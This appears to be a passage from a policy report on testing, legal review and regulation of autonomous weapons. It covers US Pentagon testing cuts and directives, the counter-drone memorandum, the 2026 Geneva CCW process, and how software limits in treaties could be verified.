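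The Department of Defense directive requires autonomous weapons to be "sufficiently robust" to minimise the probability and consequences of failures. It doesn't give a failure rate, so officials have to decide what rate is acceptable and therefore how many trials are enough.

### Conditions like those tested

The limit applies only if the trials resemble actual use. Suppose all 300 trials take place in clear weather, but a tenth of the weapon's missions will be in snow. If snow makes the weapon fail half the time, its overall failure rate could be almost 6%, although the testers calculated a limit of 1%. This is distribution shift again, and more trials in clear weather would not reveal it. Moving 30 of the trials to snow would probably reveal such a large problem, but if the weapon succeeded in all 30, the limit on its failure rate in snow would still be 10%.

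An average error rate over all test conditions can also mislead. If decoys fool a recogniser 40% of the time and everything else fools it 0.1% of the time, the enemy will put out more decoys, and the error rate in use will be higher than the test average.

The trials must also be independent. If a drone flies past the same tank 300 times in one afternoon, with the same light and background, the testers learn little more than they would from a few flights. They would learn more from 300 flights past different vehicles in different places, but those would take longer and cost more.

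### From simulation to service

Hall distinguishes verification, which checks that software meets its requirements, from validation, which checks that it works as intended. A Patriot system that classified a descending Tornado jet as a missile could pass verification, because the jet met the programmed criteria for a missile, but it would fail validation. A full test programme needs several stages to cover both.

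| Stage | What testers do | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Run the software through thousands of modelled engagements | Anything the model leaves out |
| Range trials | Use the real weapon against instrumented targets in controlled conditions | Confused crews and a resourceful enemy |
| Operational testing | Let ordinary crews use it in realistic missions | Rare failures |
| Monitoring in service | Compare logs of real use with the test results | Mistakes that nobody records |
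| Retesting after a change | Repeat the trials that the change could affect | Effects the engineers did not expect |

A computer can simulate 30,000 engagements overnight, but the results are evidence about the real weapon only as far as the simulation matches reality. Testers therefore use range trials to check the simulation as well as the weapon. If a simulation predicts that 95% of shots will hit and only 12 of 20 hit on the range, the simulation is almost certainly wrong, and its 30,000 runs are weak evidence of how the weapon will perform.

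In operational testing, soldiers who did not design the weapon use it. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight, explains that this stage assesses whether a weapon will be useful in combat and not only whether it meets technical specifications. It can also reveal dangerous faults, but this helps only if somebody acts on the results, which the Army failed to do with the Patriot before 2003.

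Monitoring extends testing into real use. Suppose 1% of a recogniser's alarms were false in trials, but 30 of its first 1,000 alarms in service are false. At the old rate there would be about ten, and chance alone would hardly ever produce 30, so something has changed. Commanders can restrict the weapon while engineers find out what. Monitoring requires a record of what the weapon attacked. An air-defence battery can keep one, but a loitering munition destroys its own memory along with its target, so its operators need to receive its last pictures by radio or send another drone to look at the wreck.

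### Retesting after an update

Test results apply only to the version that engineers tested. If 3,000 trials without a failure show that version 1 fails at most once in 1,000 uses, and engineers then retrain its recogniser, those trials don't establish the failure rate of version 2. A recogniser that has learned to identify snow-covered tanks may have become worse at recognising tractors, and nobody can rule this out by reading the program.

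Repeating every trial after every update is often impractical. At 60 trials a day, 3,000 trials take 50 days. If the enemy changes its camouflage every eight weeks, the updated model will be ready for use only six days before the next change. In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examine more broadly whether the Pentagon's rules for buying software suit AI systems whose data and models keep changing.

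A limited retest is reasonable if engineers can show which parts of the weapon a change can affect. For example, if an update changes only the colours on an operator's display and leaves the targeting program bit-for-bit identical, the 3,000 trials still apply to the targeting. The crew should try the new display, however, because colours can mislead people.

After retraining a recogniser, engineers can run the old and new models on the same recordings. If the models disagree on 200 of 100,000 recorded scenes, people can check those 200 in a day or two. If they find no wrong attacks that the new model introduced, then by the rule of three it introduces such errors in at most about 3 in 100,000 scenes like those recorded. The old evidence remains useful because the new model is at most slightly worse in familiar conditions.

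Testing an updated model on old recordings has two weaknesses. The recordings don't contain the new camouflage that prompted the update, so engineers need fresh trials against it. They also can't show what the weapon's sensors would have picked up if it had behaved differently. If the new model makes a drone turn earlier, its camera will capture scenes that aren't in any recording. A weapon that steers itself therefore needs some live flights even after a small change.

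### Weapons reviews

A weapons review is the legal examination of a new weapon. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, after which the campaign group Article 36 is named, requires states to determine whether international law would prohibit the weapon's use in some or all circumstances. Reviewers generally ask:

- whether a treaty bans the weapon outright, as one does anti-personnel mines for its members
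- whether the weapon causes unnecessary suffering by its nature
- whether its users can direct it at a military target and limit its effects
- whether the intended way of using it would be lawful

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, but far fewer have described a regular procedure for such reviews. Australia, Belgium, Norway, Sweden and the United Kingdom are among those that have. The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts reviews under its own policy. States don't have to publish the results, so outsiders usually can't tell how strict a review was.

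The third question is the hardest for an autonomous weapon. A rifle fires where a soldier points it, but where a loitering munition strikes also depends on its recogniser. A lawyer therefore needs to know the recogniser's error rates and where testers measured them. If the evidence covers only open country, the lawyer can approve the weapon only for use there. Such conditions should be part of the weapon's operating envelope and the crew's instructions.

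According to Hall, any American munition that the services may use in joint operations also needs a separate safety review, which covers storage, handling, transport and use. The assessment begins before development, when the organisation that wants an autonomous weapon must weigh its risks against its benefits and compare the planned use with policy and law. A weapon can pass the safety review but fail the legal one if, for example, it is safe to store and launch but cannot distinguish an army lorry from a farmer's.

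Networks make both reviews harder. In the earlier vegetable market example, lawyers could have approved the loitering munition on good evidence, because an operator drew its search areas from recent video. The army then let software draw the areas from an old database. An ordinary weapons review might not cover the software or the database, because neither is a weapon, even though together they determined what the munition attacked.

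Even a review of the whole network may soon be out of date. If a munition depends on 12 programs and databases, and each changes twice a year, some part of the network changes about every two weeks. Lawyers can't repeat a full review that often. They could instead approve the munition on the condition that it accepts a search area only if the message includes an image taken in the past 24 hours. Engineers can test whether it rejects messages without one, regardless of changes elsewhere in the network. But the munition can't detect a false date on an old image, so someone still has to check the network's records.

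### Cuts to the Pentagon's test office

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), an independent office in the Pentagon, oversees the armed forces' operational tests and reports to Congress. According to a letter published by Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026), Congress established DOT&E in 1983, after M16 rifles malfunctioned in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun failed in tests.

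Defence Secretary Hegseth ordered large cuts to the Department of Defense's operational testing office in May 2025. His memorandum, *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), limited the office to 30 civilian positions and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The memorandum says the office performed "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" and that the changes would save more than $300 million a year.

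GAO, the congressional auditor, examined the effects in *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026). The office had 126 authorised civilian posts before the memorandum, 106 of them filled, according to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026). The figures in a table in GAO's appendix add up to 30 posts in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026, so the office has recovered a little. The table's figures for before the cuts add up to only 89 posts, perhaps because it leaves some out.

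The number of weapon programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in fiscal year 2024 to 173 in 2025. It had been between 237 and 266 in the previous four years. Some programmes left the list because they had finished testing, merged or been cancelled, and the office decided that others no longer needed oversight. The office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and nearly six just after them. With 45 posts, it would have about four per post if the list stayed the same length.

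Staff told GAO that they had been given more programmes, programmes in unfamiliar fields, or both. They thought troops were now more likely to receive weapons with undocumented shortfalls. One of the gaps was in electronic warfare, which is especially important for drones that have to withstand jamming. The end of a support contract also disrupted access to test data for about two months. GAO acknowledges that the changes streamlined some processes, and although it reports a greater risk, it does not identify a faulty weapon that testing had missed. But only a year had passed, and a rare fault might take much longer to appear.

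Programmes on a faster purchasing route, known as the middle tier of acquisition, receive the least oversight. Only 15 of about 110 such programmes were on the office's list in February 2026, according to the letter from Senator Elizabeth Warren's office. Staff worried that the armed forces might choose this route to avoid some tests.

By the end of July 2026, the office had also removed its public annual reports from its website. A Pentagon official said foreign adversaries could use AI to compile the reports into detailed profiles of American weaknesses, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). This concern is reasonable for future reports but less convincing for old ones, which anyone could have copied already. Members of Congress argue that the law requires an unclassified version. Without one, outsiders will know even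 less about how autonomous weapons perform in tests.

### Code written by AI

AI tools can now write nearly complete applications and the tests for them, according to the National Academies' *Defense Software for a Contested Future* (2025). The Department of War (the Trump administration's name for the Department of Defense) set rules for such code in *Accelerated Mission Software* (2026), an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. The instruction encourages developers to use AI but treats what it writes as "unverified input". AI-generated code needs the same or similar review and testing as human-written code, and a person must review and approve any AI-generated change to functions critical to security or safety. Developers remain accountable for the code.

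For software that uses AI, such as a drone's recogniser, the instruction requires developers to set measurable performance benchmarks, check them before deployment and keep monitoring them in use. Research and prototype software is exempt until the department acquires it or uses it in operations. This exemption is sensible for experiments, but a prototype sent straight to a battlefield will need much of this evidence quickly.

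The review requirement could fail, like other human checks, because reviewers can't keep up with the volume of work. Suppose an AI tool changes 10,000 lines of a weapon's software a day and a careful engineer can review 200 lines an hour. Each day's changes take 50 hours to review, so the team needs at least seven engineers working eight-hour days, or it must accept less careful reviews. The Department of War's *AI & Agentic Workflow Design and Governance* warns that teams that adopt AI coding faster without better governance increase their risk along with their output.

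Automated tests help only if they don't repeat the code's mistakes. If an AI tool misreads a specification and treats altitudes in feet as metres, it may write tests with the same error, and the code will pass them. The instruction also covers AI-written tests, so a reviewer should check both the code and the tests. It would be safer still to have someone who hasn't seen the code write the most important tests from the specification.

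### The counter-drone memorandum

Hegseth signed a memorandum on 28 September 2026 to speed up the approval of weapons and other equipment for defence against drones. Some of this equipment jams a drone's radio link and some shoots the drone down, so only part of it consists of autonomous weapons. The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty* reproduces the department's summary. The main changes to reviews are:

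- Once equipment has passed a safety review in a particular configuration and for a particular use case, the armed services may review it again only after a material change that adds a risk.
- Lawyers should generally complete a weapons review within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- Approvers must treat delay as an operational risk, and must explain any refusal in writing to a counter-drone task force, JIATF-401.
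- If an approver has not acted within 30 days, the applicant informs Hegseth's office.

ExecutiveGov adds that approvers must use test results and approvals from other parts of the government, and will grant interim or conditional approval if testing indicates a low or manageable risk. The memorandum doesn't change the rules on when troops may use the equipment.

*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) describes a 5 November correction that changed the role of some lawyers. In the first version, a deputy general counsel for unmanned systems would give legal assistance and help coordinate a review before fielding. The corrected copy removes both references. Under it, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's legal adviser, and officials are to record a delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction".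 The Pentagon did not immediately explain the correction, and Vincent doesn't report any change to the time limit for legal reviews.

The restriction on repeat safety reviews makes sense if the circumstances are the same. If the Army has fired an interceptor 300 times without a failure, the Navy learns little by firing it another 300 times in the same conditions. However, officials may classify a desert base and a base beside a civilian airport as the same use case, even though a wrong shot is far more likely to hit an airliner near the airport. They also have to decide whether retraining a recogniser counts as a material change. Retraining can introduce unexpected errors, so it would be prudent to treat it as material until a comparison with the old model shows otherwise.

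Ten days may be enough to review a new version of a familiar gun, but too short for a weapon with an opaque target recogniser. The period starts only once lawyers have the necessary information, so they can ask for better test data first. Their incentives have changed, though, because an official who refuses a request must explain the refusal to the task force, and the published summaries mention no similar duty for one who approves it.

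### The costs of delay

The officials argue that troops remain exposed to drones while paperwork is pending. A task force spokesman said the memorandum works by "treating administrative delay as risk" (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*). The Pentagon's inspector general had already called for urgent action in January (DoD Office of Inspector General, 2026, *Immediate Attention Required to Protect DoD Covered Assets Against Unmanned Aircraft Systems*). Hegseth has applied the same reasoning to weapons in general, saying he meant to "increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk" (quoted in Military Times, 2026, *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight*).

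The argument is sound in principle, because people can die because of a delay as well as because of a faulty weapon. Whether it justifies skipping a test depends on how many deaths to expect from each. Suppose a new counter-drone weapon needs three more months of tests and has a 10% chance of a serious fault. The tests would find any such fault, which would otherwise cause one fatal accident.

| | Base at the front | Base near a civilian airport |
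|---|---|---|
| Lives the weapon would save each month | 4 | 0.1 |
| Expected deaths from waiting three months | 12 | 0.3 |
| Deaths in the accident | 20 | 150 |
| Expected deaths from skipping the tests | 2 | 15 |

The army should use the weapon immediately at the front and keep testing it, but wait before using it near the airport. Officials can allow for this difference by limiting interim approvals to places where the evidence is good enough or an accident would do little harm. The memorandum's title, however, is about American airspace, where civilian aircraft are common and drone incursions have mainly raised fears of surveillance. The officials' argument is weaker there than in a war, although a drone over an American base could also carry explosives.

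Critics answer that weak testing also leads to deaths. Warren wrote to Hegseth in June 2025 that the cuts to the test office "will cost service members' lives" (Senator Elizabeth Warren's office, 2025). Her prediction is no better proven than the officials' claim, but the M16 rifles in Vietnam show that hurried or inadequate testing can harm the troops it was supposed to help. The letter of August 2026 asked Hegseth to reverse the cuts, explain how he had calculated the savings and restore the public reports. It predates the counter-drone memorandum, so it doesn't address the limits on repeat safety reviews.

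Both sides could probably save time without giving up evidence. Some of the delays the memorandum is meant to reduce, such as slow approval of radio frequencies, have little to do with whether a weapon recognises the right target. Testers can also save time by starting earlier, while a design is still easy to change. In December 2025 GAO found that the policies for most of the Pentagon's spending on weapons largely did not reflect practices such as involving testers early. According to the August letter, the Pentagon had not yet addressed any of GAO's 13 recommendations.

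## National policies and international rules

Governments decide how much testing and review an autonomous weapon gets, and they can change those requirements. The United States was due to rewrite its main directive on autonomous weapons by September 2026. That same month, diplomats in Geneva agreed on a description of autonomous weapons and a set of possible rules for them, but not on whether the rules should be binding.

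### Directive 3000.09

The US Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023) requires appropriate human judgment. It also requires a weapon to work as expected in realistic conditions against an enemy who adapts to it. If the weapon can't complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended, it has to break off or ask an operator for more input. Operators need displays that are easy to understand, feedback on the weapon's status, and a clear procedure for switching its functions on and off. If Hawley's account of the F/A-18 shootdown is right, clearer feedback might have reminded the tactical director that his batteries were in automatic mode.

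Developers must test a weapon's hardware and software however the department buys it, and test again after changes. Some weapons also need senior approval. Before troops receive one of these, officials must verify that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour, and that someone is watching for changes in its surroundings, data and use. An under secretary oversees the setting of "minimum thresholds of risk and reliability".

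Senior approval requires three officials to agree before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition joins them for the second. Four groups of autonomous weapons are exempt from review.

| Weapon | Senior review | Reason |
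|---|---|---|
| Drone whose pilot selects every target | No | Semi-autonomous |
| Supervised close-in gun on a crewed warship | No | Local defence against objects |
| Supervised gun that protects an uncrewed boat | No | Defence of a deployed unmanned vessel against objects |
| Automatic jammer used against drones | No | Neither lethal nor physical force, and only against objects |
| Loitering munition that searches for vehicles | Yes | Attacks what it finds, not local defence |
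| Automatic gun that shoots people at a fence | Yes | The exemptions cover only objects |

The directive therefore doesn't ban weapons that select people as targets, but it requires senior officials to review them. The exemption for local defence is reasonable given the speed of the attacks it covers, but it depends on what the weapon is meant to attack, not on what it might hit by mistake. A Patriot battery that defends a base against missiles would probably be exempt, although Patriots killed three allied airmen in 2003. Exempt weapons still have to meet the directive's requirements on testing, training and legal review.

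In cases of "urgent military need", which the directive doesn't define, any of the four officials may ask the deputy secretary of defence to waive the senior review. The department must still test the weapon and review its legality, but the senior reviewers no longer check that it has done so properly. The directive itself doesn't require the department to publish its approvals or waivers, so it gives outsiders no way to tell how often the department grants either.

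The directive also doesn't apply to systems that are not weapons, so it doesn't cover a decision-support system such as Maven unless the department treats the software as part of a weapon, as CSIS recommends. The strike on the school at Minab would not have required a senior review under the directive, because people had chosen where the missiles would go.

### The overdue revision

The White House memorandum of 5 June 2026, NSPM-11, gave the department until 3 September to issue an updated directive. By early December there was no reliable public report that it had issued one, so the 2023 text is still the latest public version.

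NSPM-11 gives some idea of what the update may contain. It requires military AI to be "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable", and defines each word. Robustness means maintaining performance in varied circumstances, "including outside intended operating conditions". This is an odd goal for a weapon, because engineers cannot test every unintended condition, and a weapon operating in one should usually hold fire instead of trying to perform as before. Controllability means that people can monitor a system and take corrective action. They can do this with a supervised gun, but not with a drone that has lost its radio link.

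The memorandum doesn't mention human judgment over the use of force, so it doesn't require the department to keep or drop the 2023 requirement. It calls for AI that respects the chain of command, which could be compatible with much less human involvement in each attack. The updated directive must also fit the memorandum's terms for suppliers. After that, the department must review the directive every year. Frequent reviews make sense for fast-changing software, but the rules could go through several versions between the first and second approvals of a weapon that takes four years to develop.

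Stricter rules would achieve little unless staff followed them. The 2023 directive relies on the department's principles and strategy for "responsible AI". In a report of 14 October 2026, GAO examined how projects apply the related guidelines. According to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026), GAO surveyed ten officials, each working on a different AI project. Four said their project's requirements were not aligned with the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would keep monitoring the system once it was in use. The division that teaches staff about the guidelines had filled three of its ten posts.

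Ten projects out of more than 300 is a small sample. Some were at an early stage, and not all were weapons. The guidelines are also a memo, not a binding instruction. But monitoring can reveal errors that trials missed, so the officials' uncertainty about it is worrying.

### The Autonomous Warfare Command

On 30 September 2026, Hegseth announced a new command that would build and provide autonomous and robotic systems for the whole US military. A four-star officer would lead it, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities*. A Pentagon team called Project Agincourt is setting up the command and reports directly to Hegseth.

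Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, describes a memo of 30 November that contains the team's plans. The Pentagon intends to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January 2027, and the command should reach initial capability by 1 October. A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress. If Congress doesn't pass the necessary law, Hegseth can delegate his existing powers, according to the memo.

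The plans reported so far for the new command don't change the approval rules for autonomous weapons, but they may leave a gap in who has to apply them. Directive 3000.09 requires the heads of the military departments, the defence agencies and Special Operations Command to test weapons, monitor them and arrange legal reviews. Other combatant commanders' duties mainly concern use, such as using a weapon in a way consistent with its design and testing. Hegseth wants the new command to have "service-like authorities", and the team is due to talk to Congress about powers to buy equipment. If the command buys its own weapons, the revised directive should give it the same duties as Special Operations Command.

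A single headquarters could make autonomous weapons safer by collecting engagement logs from every service. If the same recogniser failed in Army and Navy drones, the headquarters could notice and send both services a correction. But its mission is to build cheap unmanned systems quickly and in large numbers, and its officers will probably expect their superiors to judge them on that, so they would have little reason to delay a drone for another month of trials. The headquarters therefore makes independent testers more important, just after the Pentagon has cut most of the posts in its operational test office.

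### Other governments

Since 2022, British policy has required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. A person may supervise the weapon as it operates or set its limits beforehand, so the policy resembles the American one.

China told the Geneva expert group in the same year that states should prohibit "unacceptable" autonomous weapons. It described these as lethal weapons that work without any human control, cannot be stopped once started, kill indiscriminately, and learn to do more than people expected. Hardly any narrow weapon fits this description. Operators can switch off a close-in gun, for example, and a Harpy doesn't learn new tasks. China could therefore support such a ban without giving up most of the weapons described in this report.

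Russia has long argued that existing law is enough and has opposed a treaty. Israel has also preferred to rely on existing law. Ukraine would probably find it hard to accept a rule that a person must be able to stop every attack, because Russian jamming often makes that impossible.

### The Geneva process

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), adopted in 1980, restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Separate protocols cover specific kinds of weapons, including mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. States have discussed autonomous weapons under the convention since 2014. They decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint statement with Amnesty International and the campaign Stop Killer Robots, blames years of stalemate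 largely on states that used the consensus rule to prevent progress.

Most of the work took place in a Group of Governmental Experts. Its task from 2024 to 2026 was to agree on the elements of an instrument "without prejudging its nature", according to the agenda in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). Diplomats could therefore work on the wording of rules before deciding whether those rules would be a treaty or just advice. This probably made agreement possible, since a state that opposes a treaty can more easily accept strong wording that may never bind it.

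The group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026, as its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a United Nations preparatory meeting. Some text was still unsettled at the final session that Friday, so he proposed to "stop the clock" and called the delegates back for the evening.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon in the elements

Paragraph 25 of the report describes the weapons that the elements cover. According to a United Nations transcript of the 4 September session, made by speech recognition, the chair explained that the description is based on what a system "is capable of doing". The group had considered and rejected wording based on what its makers designed it to do.

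The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, by contrast, counts a weapon as semi-autonomous if its makers intend it to attack only targets that an operator has selected. Suppose a drone's software can choose a vehicle by itself, but the manual tells pilots always to mark the target first. The drone might count as semi-autonomous under the directive but autonomous under the Geneva definition. The Geneva definition is safer in one respect, because a pilot under pressure may ignore the manual and let the software choose. But it also covers every close-in gun with an automatic mode, including guns that crews mostly operate by hand.

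Like the directive, the Geneva description counts a missile as autonomous if the people planning the attack name only a class of target, but not if they have chosen a "specific group of targets". In a working paper on the July draft, the ICRC (2026) calls the description "workable and principled" and urges states not to weaken it.

The description also matters for weapons that depend on a network. An earlier draft, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), refers to a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and technological components. If software draws a search area and sends it straight to a loitering munition, the two could form such a combination. But if an officer first approves a list of 80 sites, as in the vegetable market example, that may count as human intervention and leave the software outside the description. The rules could then fail to cover the least reliable part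 of the system, even if the officer spent only seconds on the approval.

### Failures the elements could reduce

The elements also contain prohibitions, references to human judgement and control, and a paragraph on legal reviews. The table matches these provisions with failures described earlier. The matches are inferences, because the elements cover kinds of weapons and uses, not particular accidents.

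| Element | Failure it could reduce | Failure it could miss |
|---|---|---|
| Description based on capability | Use of an automatic mode that nobody reviewed | Errors in target lists that a person approves |
| Prohibitions | Use of weapons that crews cannot direct at lawful targets | A rare fault in a lawful weapon |
| Human judgement and control | A drone that picks a new target by itself | An old record that a careful officer also believes |
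| Legal reviews | Use in places where nobody measured the error rate | Changes to software or databases after the review |

None of the elements would have corrected the Patriot's clock error. General rules can require testing, but engineers still have to find the missing routine. The elements could do more to prevent weapons from being used in the wrong place. The expert group had already agreed in 2023 that states should limit the types of target an autonomous weapon can engage and the duration, area and scale of its operations.

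How much the elements require depends on how states interpret them. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye, which develops armed drones, said just before the final session that it would accept the report on the understanding that the elements create no new legal obligations, even where they use the word "must". Because Türkiye has not joined Additional Protocol I, it regards the paragraph on legal reviews as adding nothing to its existing duties. It also said that "control" does not mean constant direct human control, and that a weapon may act autonomously within limits a person has authorised in advance.

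The last point is reasonable, since a close-in gun could not work under any other rule. But together the reservations leave little that Türkiye would have to change. If other governments read the text in the same way, they have agreed more on wording than on how to act. Some campaigners were also disappointed with the wording. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists an event held during the session about "the retreat from 'meaningful'", which refers to the text's omission of that word from "meaningful human control".

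### The Review Conference of November 2026

The convention's parties hold a review conference every five years. At the seventh, from 16 to 20 November 2026, they had to decide what to do with the elements. The three campaign groups wanted a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol.

The conference ended early on 21 November with a weaker decision. Government experts now have two years to develop an instrument and recommend its legal status, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). The instrument could be a binding protocol or a text that states only promise to respect. The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a "significant achievement", although the Secretary-General had wanted states to conclude a treaty by the end of 2026. The ICRC regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate one.

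The conference's outcome does not reflect how many governments favour new rules.

| Date | States | What they supported |
|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | 42 | Negotiations based on the experts' draft |
| August 2026 | Over 70 | The same |
| October 2026 | 163 | A UN committee's resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument |
| November 2026 | 98 | A legally binding instrument |

The first figure is from Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*; the second is from Stop Killer Robots (2026); the third is from the ICRC's statement as reported by A News; and the last is from Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, published halfway through the conference. The numbers measure different commitments, so the drop from 163 to 98 doesn't mean that 65 states changed their minds. A government can vote for negotiations on "an instrument"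 without wanting it to be binding. The 70 or so states in August included 66 of the convention's 128 parties, a narrow majority, but the parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

### The case for a binding treaty

The best argument for a treaty is that national policies are too easy to change. One memorandum ordered the Pentagon to rewrite Directive 3000.09 within 90 days, and one official can waive the senior review that the directive requires. Foreign civilians have no say in either decision. A state can also leave a treaty, but it usually has to do so publicly and with advance notice, which gives its neighbours time to respond.

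A treaty could also make general law more specific. *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (News, 2026) explains that existing law already requires armed forces to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. But the law doesn't state how long a weapon may search without supervision, or how large an area it may cover. Each government decides this for itself, usually in secret. A government that would prefer to limit its drones to one hour of searching may feel forced to allow six if a rival does. A common limit would give both governments a reason to be stricter.

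Supporters also want rules before these weapons spread. The UN human rights office warned before the conference that weapons that target people could become easier for armed groups and criminals to obtain unless states prohibit them. A treaty could reduce the number of factories that make such weapons and the stocks from which they could leak, although it would not bind criminal gangs. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers is an encouraging precedent because states agreed on it before armies depended on the weapon. Armies already depend on close-in guns, and it is becoming harder to agree on rules for loitering munitions before armies depend on them too.

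### The case against

Opponents of a treaty on autonomous weapons can accept the arguments about civilian harm and still doubt that a treaty would reduce it. A treaty binds only the states that join, and the governments most likely to refuse include some that use or develop the most autonomous weapons. If careful armies give up a useful weapon and careless ones keep it, civilians may be no safer. States can also leave when they feel threatened. Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided in 2025 to withdraw from the treaty banning anti-personnel mines because they feared Russia.

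A treaty may also be badly drafted and hard to correct. The Geneva description covers both guns that protect sailors from missiles and drones that hunt for people. A rule written for the drones, such as requiring a person to approve each attack, could leave a ship defenceless. The United States can revise its directive every year, whereas the convention's parties took more than ten years to agree on a mandate to begin drafting.

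ICRC wants to prohibit only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people, and to restrict the rest. A well-understood gun on a ship in open sea would remain legal, which weakens the worry about ships. The argument about states that refuse to join is stronger, but it doesn't apply equally to every kind of harm. A state has its own reasons to prevent fratricide, because the victims are its pilots and its allies. It may have much less reason to protect a farmer near an enemy road. A treaty would therefore do more to prevent harm to civilians, which is rarely the subject of a published inquiry, than to prevent fratricide, where the published accidents are concentrated.

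### Checking limits that lie in software

Even willing governments might hesitate to sign a treaty if they could not tell whether others were obeying it. Inspectors can count missiles and measure their engines, but two drones with identical hardware may differ only in a few software instructions that make one of them wait for a person's approval.

Suppose a state has 1,000 drones and fits 100 of them with a prohibited engine. Inspectors who examine 30 drones at random have about a 96% chance of finding at least one of these (1 − 0.9³⁰). If the violation is in the software instead, the state can load the permitted program on all 1,000 drones before the inspection and the prohibited one afterwards, so the inspection would not show what the drones run a week later.

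Inspectors could ask to read a weapon's software, but governments have good reasons to refuse. An enemy who knows how the software recognises targets can design better decoys, and the manufacturer may lose its trade secrets. Türkiye put on record that the Geneva report should not require anyone to share source code or training data. Inspectors would also learn less from access to an opaque neural network than from access to rule-based software.

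Demonstrating a drone on a test range reveals less to a rival than letting the rival inspect its software. But 300 flights in which the drone waits for human approval only show what it does under those conditions. A hidden mode could switch on after a certain date or a coded signal. By the rule of three, 300 trials without a failure put the failure rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. That estimate doesn't help here because it assumes the trials resemble real use, and a government that cheats will make sure they don't.

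Digital fingerprints could protect secrets better, because inspectors would not need to read a drone's program. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from the whole program, and almost any change to the program produces a different code. A state could let inspectors observe the tests, deposit the fingerprint of the program it used, and later show that its drones still carried the same one. However, the inspectors would need to trust the hardware that calculates the code, since a drone could be built to report the old fingerprint while running new software. If the state retrained its recogniser every eight weeks, it would need six or seven new fingerprints a year, each with new tests.

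Sealed logs could help investigators after a suspicious attack. If each entry includes a cryptographic hash of the previous one, altering an old entry creates a detectable mismatch. Investigators could then check whether a person approved the attack and how long that person reviewed it, but not whether they understood the evidence. A loitering munition's log would have to be stored elsewhere, because the munition is destroyed when it strikes. The state would also have to hand over the log, which it is least likely to do when the log shows a violation.

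Physical limits are the easiest to check. An inspector can measure a fuel tank, count the missiles in a launcher or examine a battery that disables the warhead when it runs down. These limits restrict how long a weapon can search and how many wrong attacks it can make, although they don't show who chooses the target. Negotiators who want a treaty with inspections could therefore start with endurance and magazine size, and leave human approval to national rules and investigations after an attack.

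Governments could also accept a treaty without inspections. The protocol on blinding lasers has none, and neither does the ordinary duty to spare civilians. Such a treaty could still influence which weapons armies order, how they train their crews and what their lawyers approve. But it would not reassure a government that expects its neighbour to cheat and believes a secret automatic mode could decide a battle.
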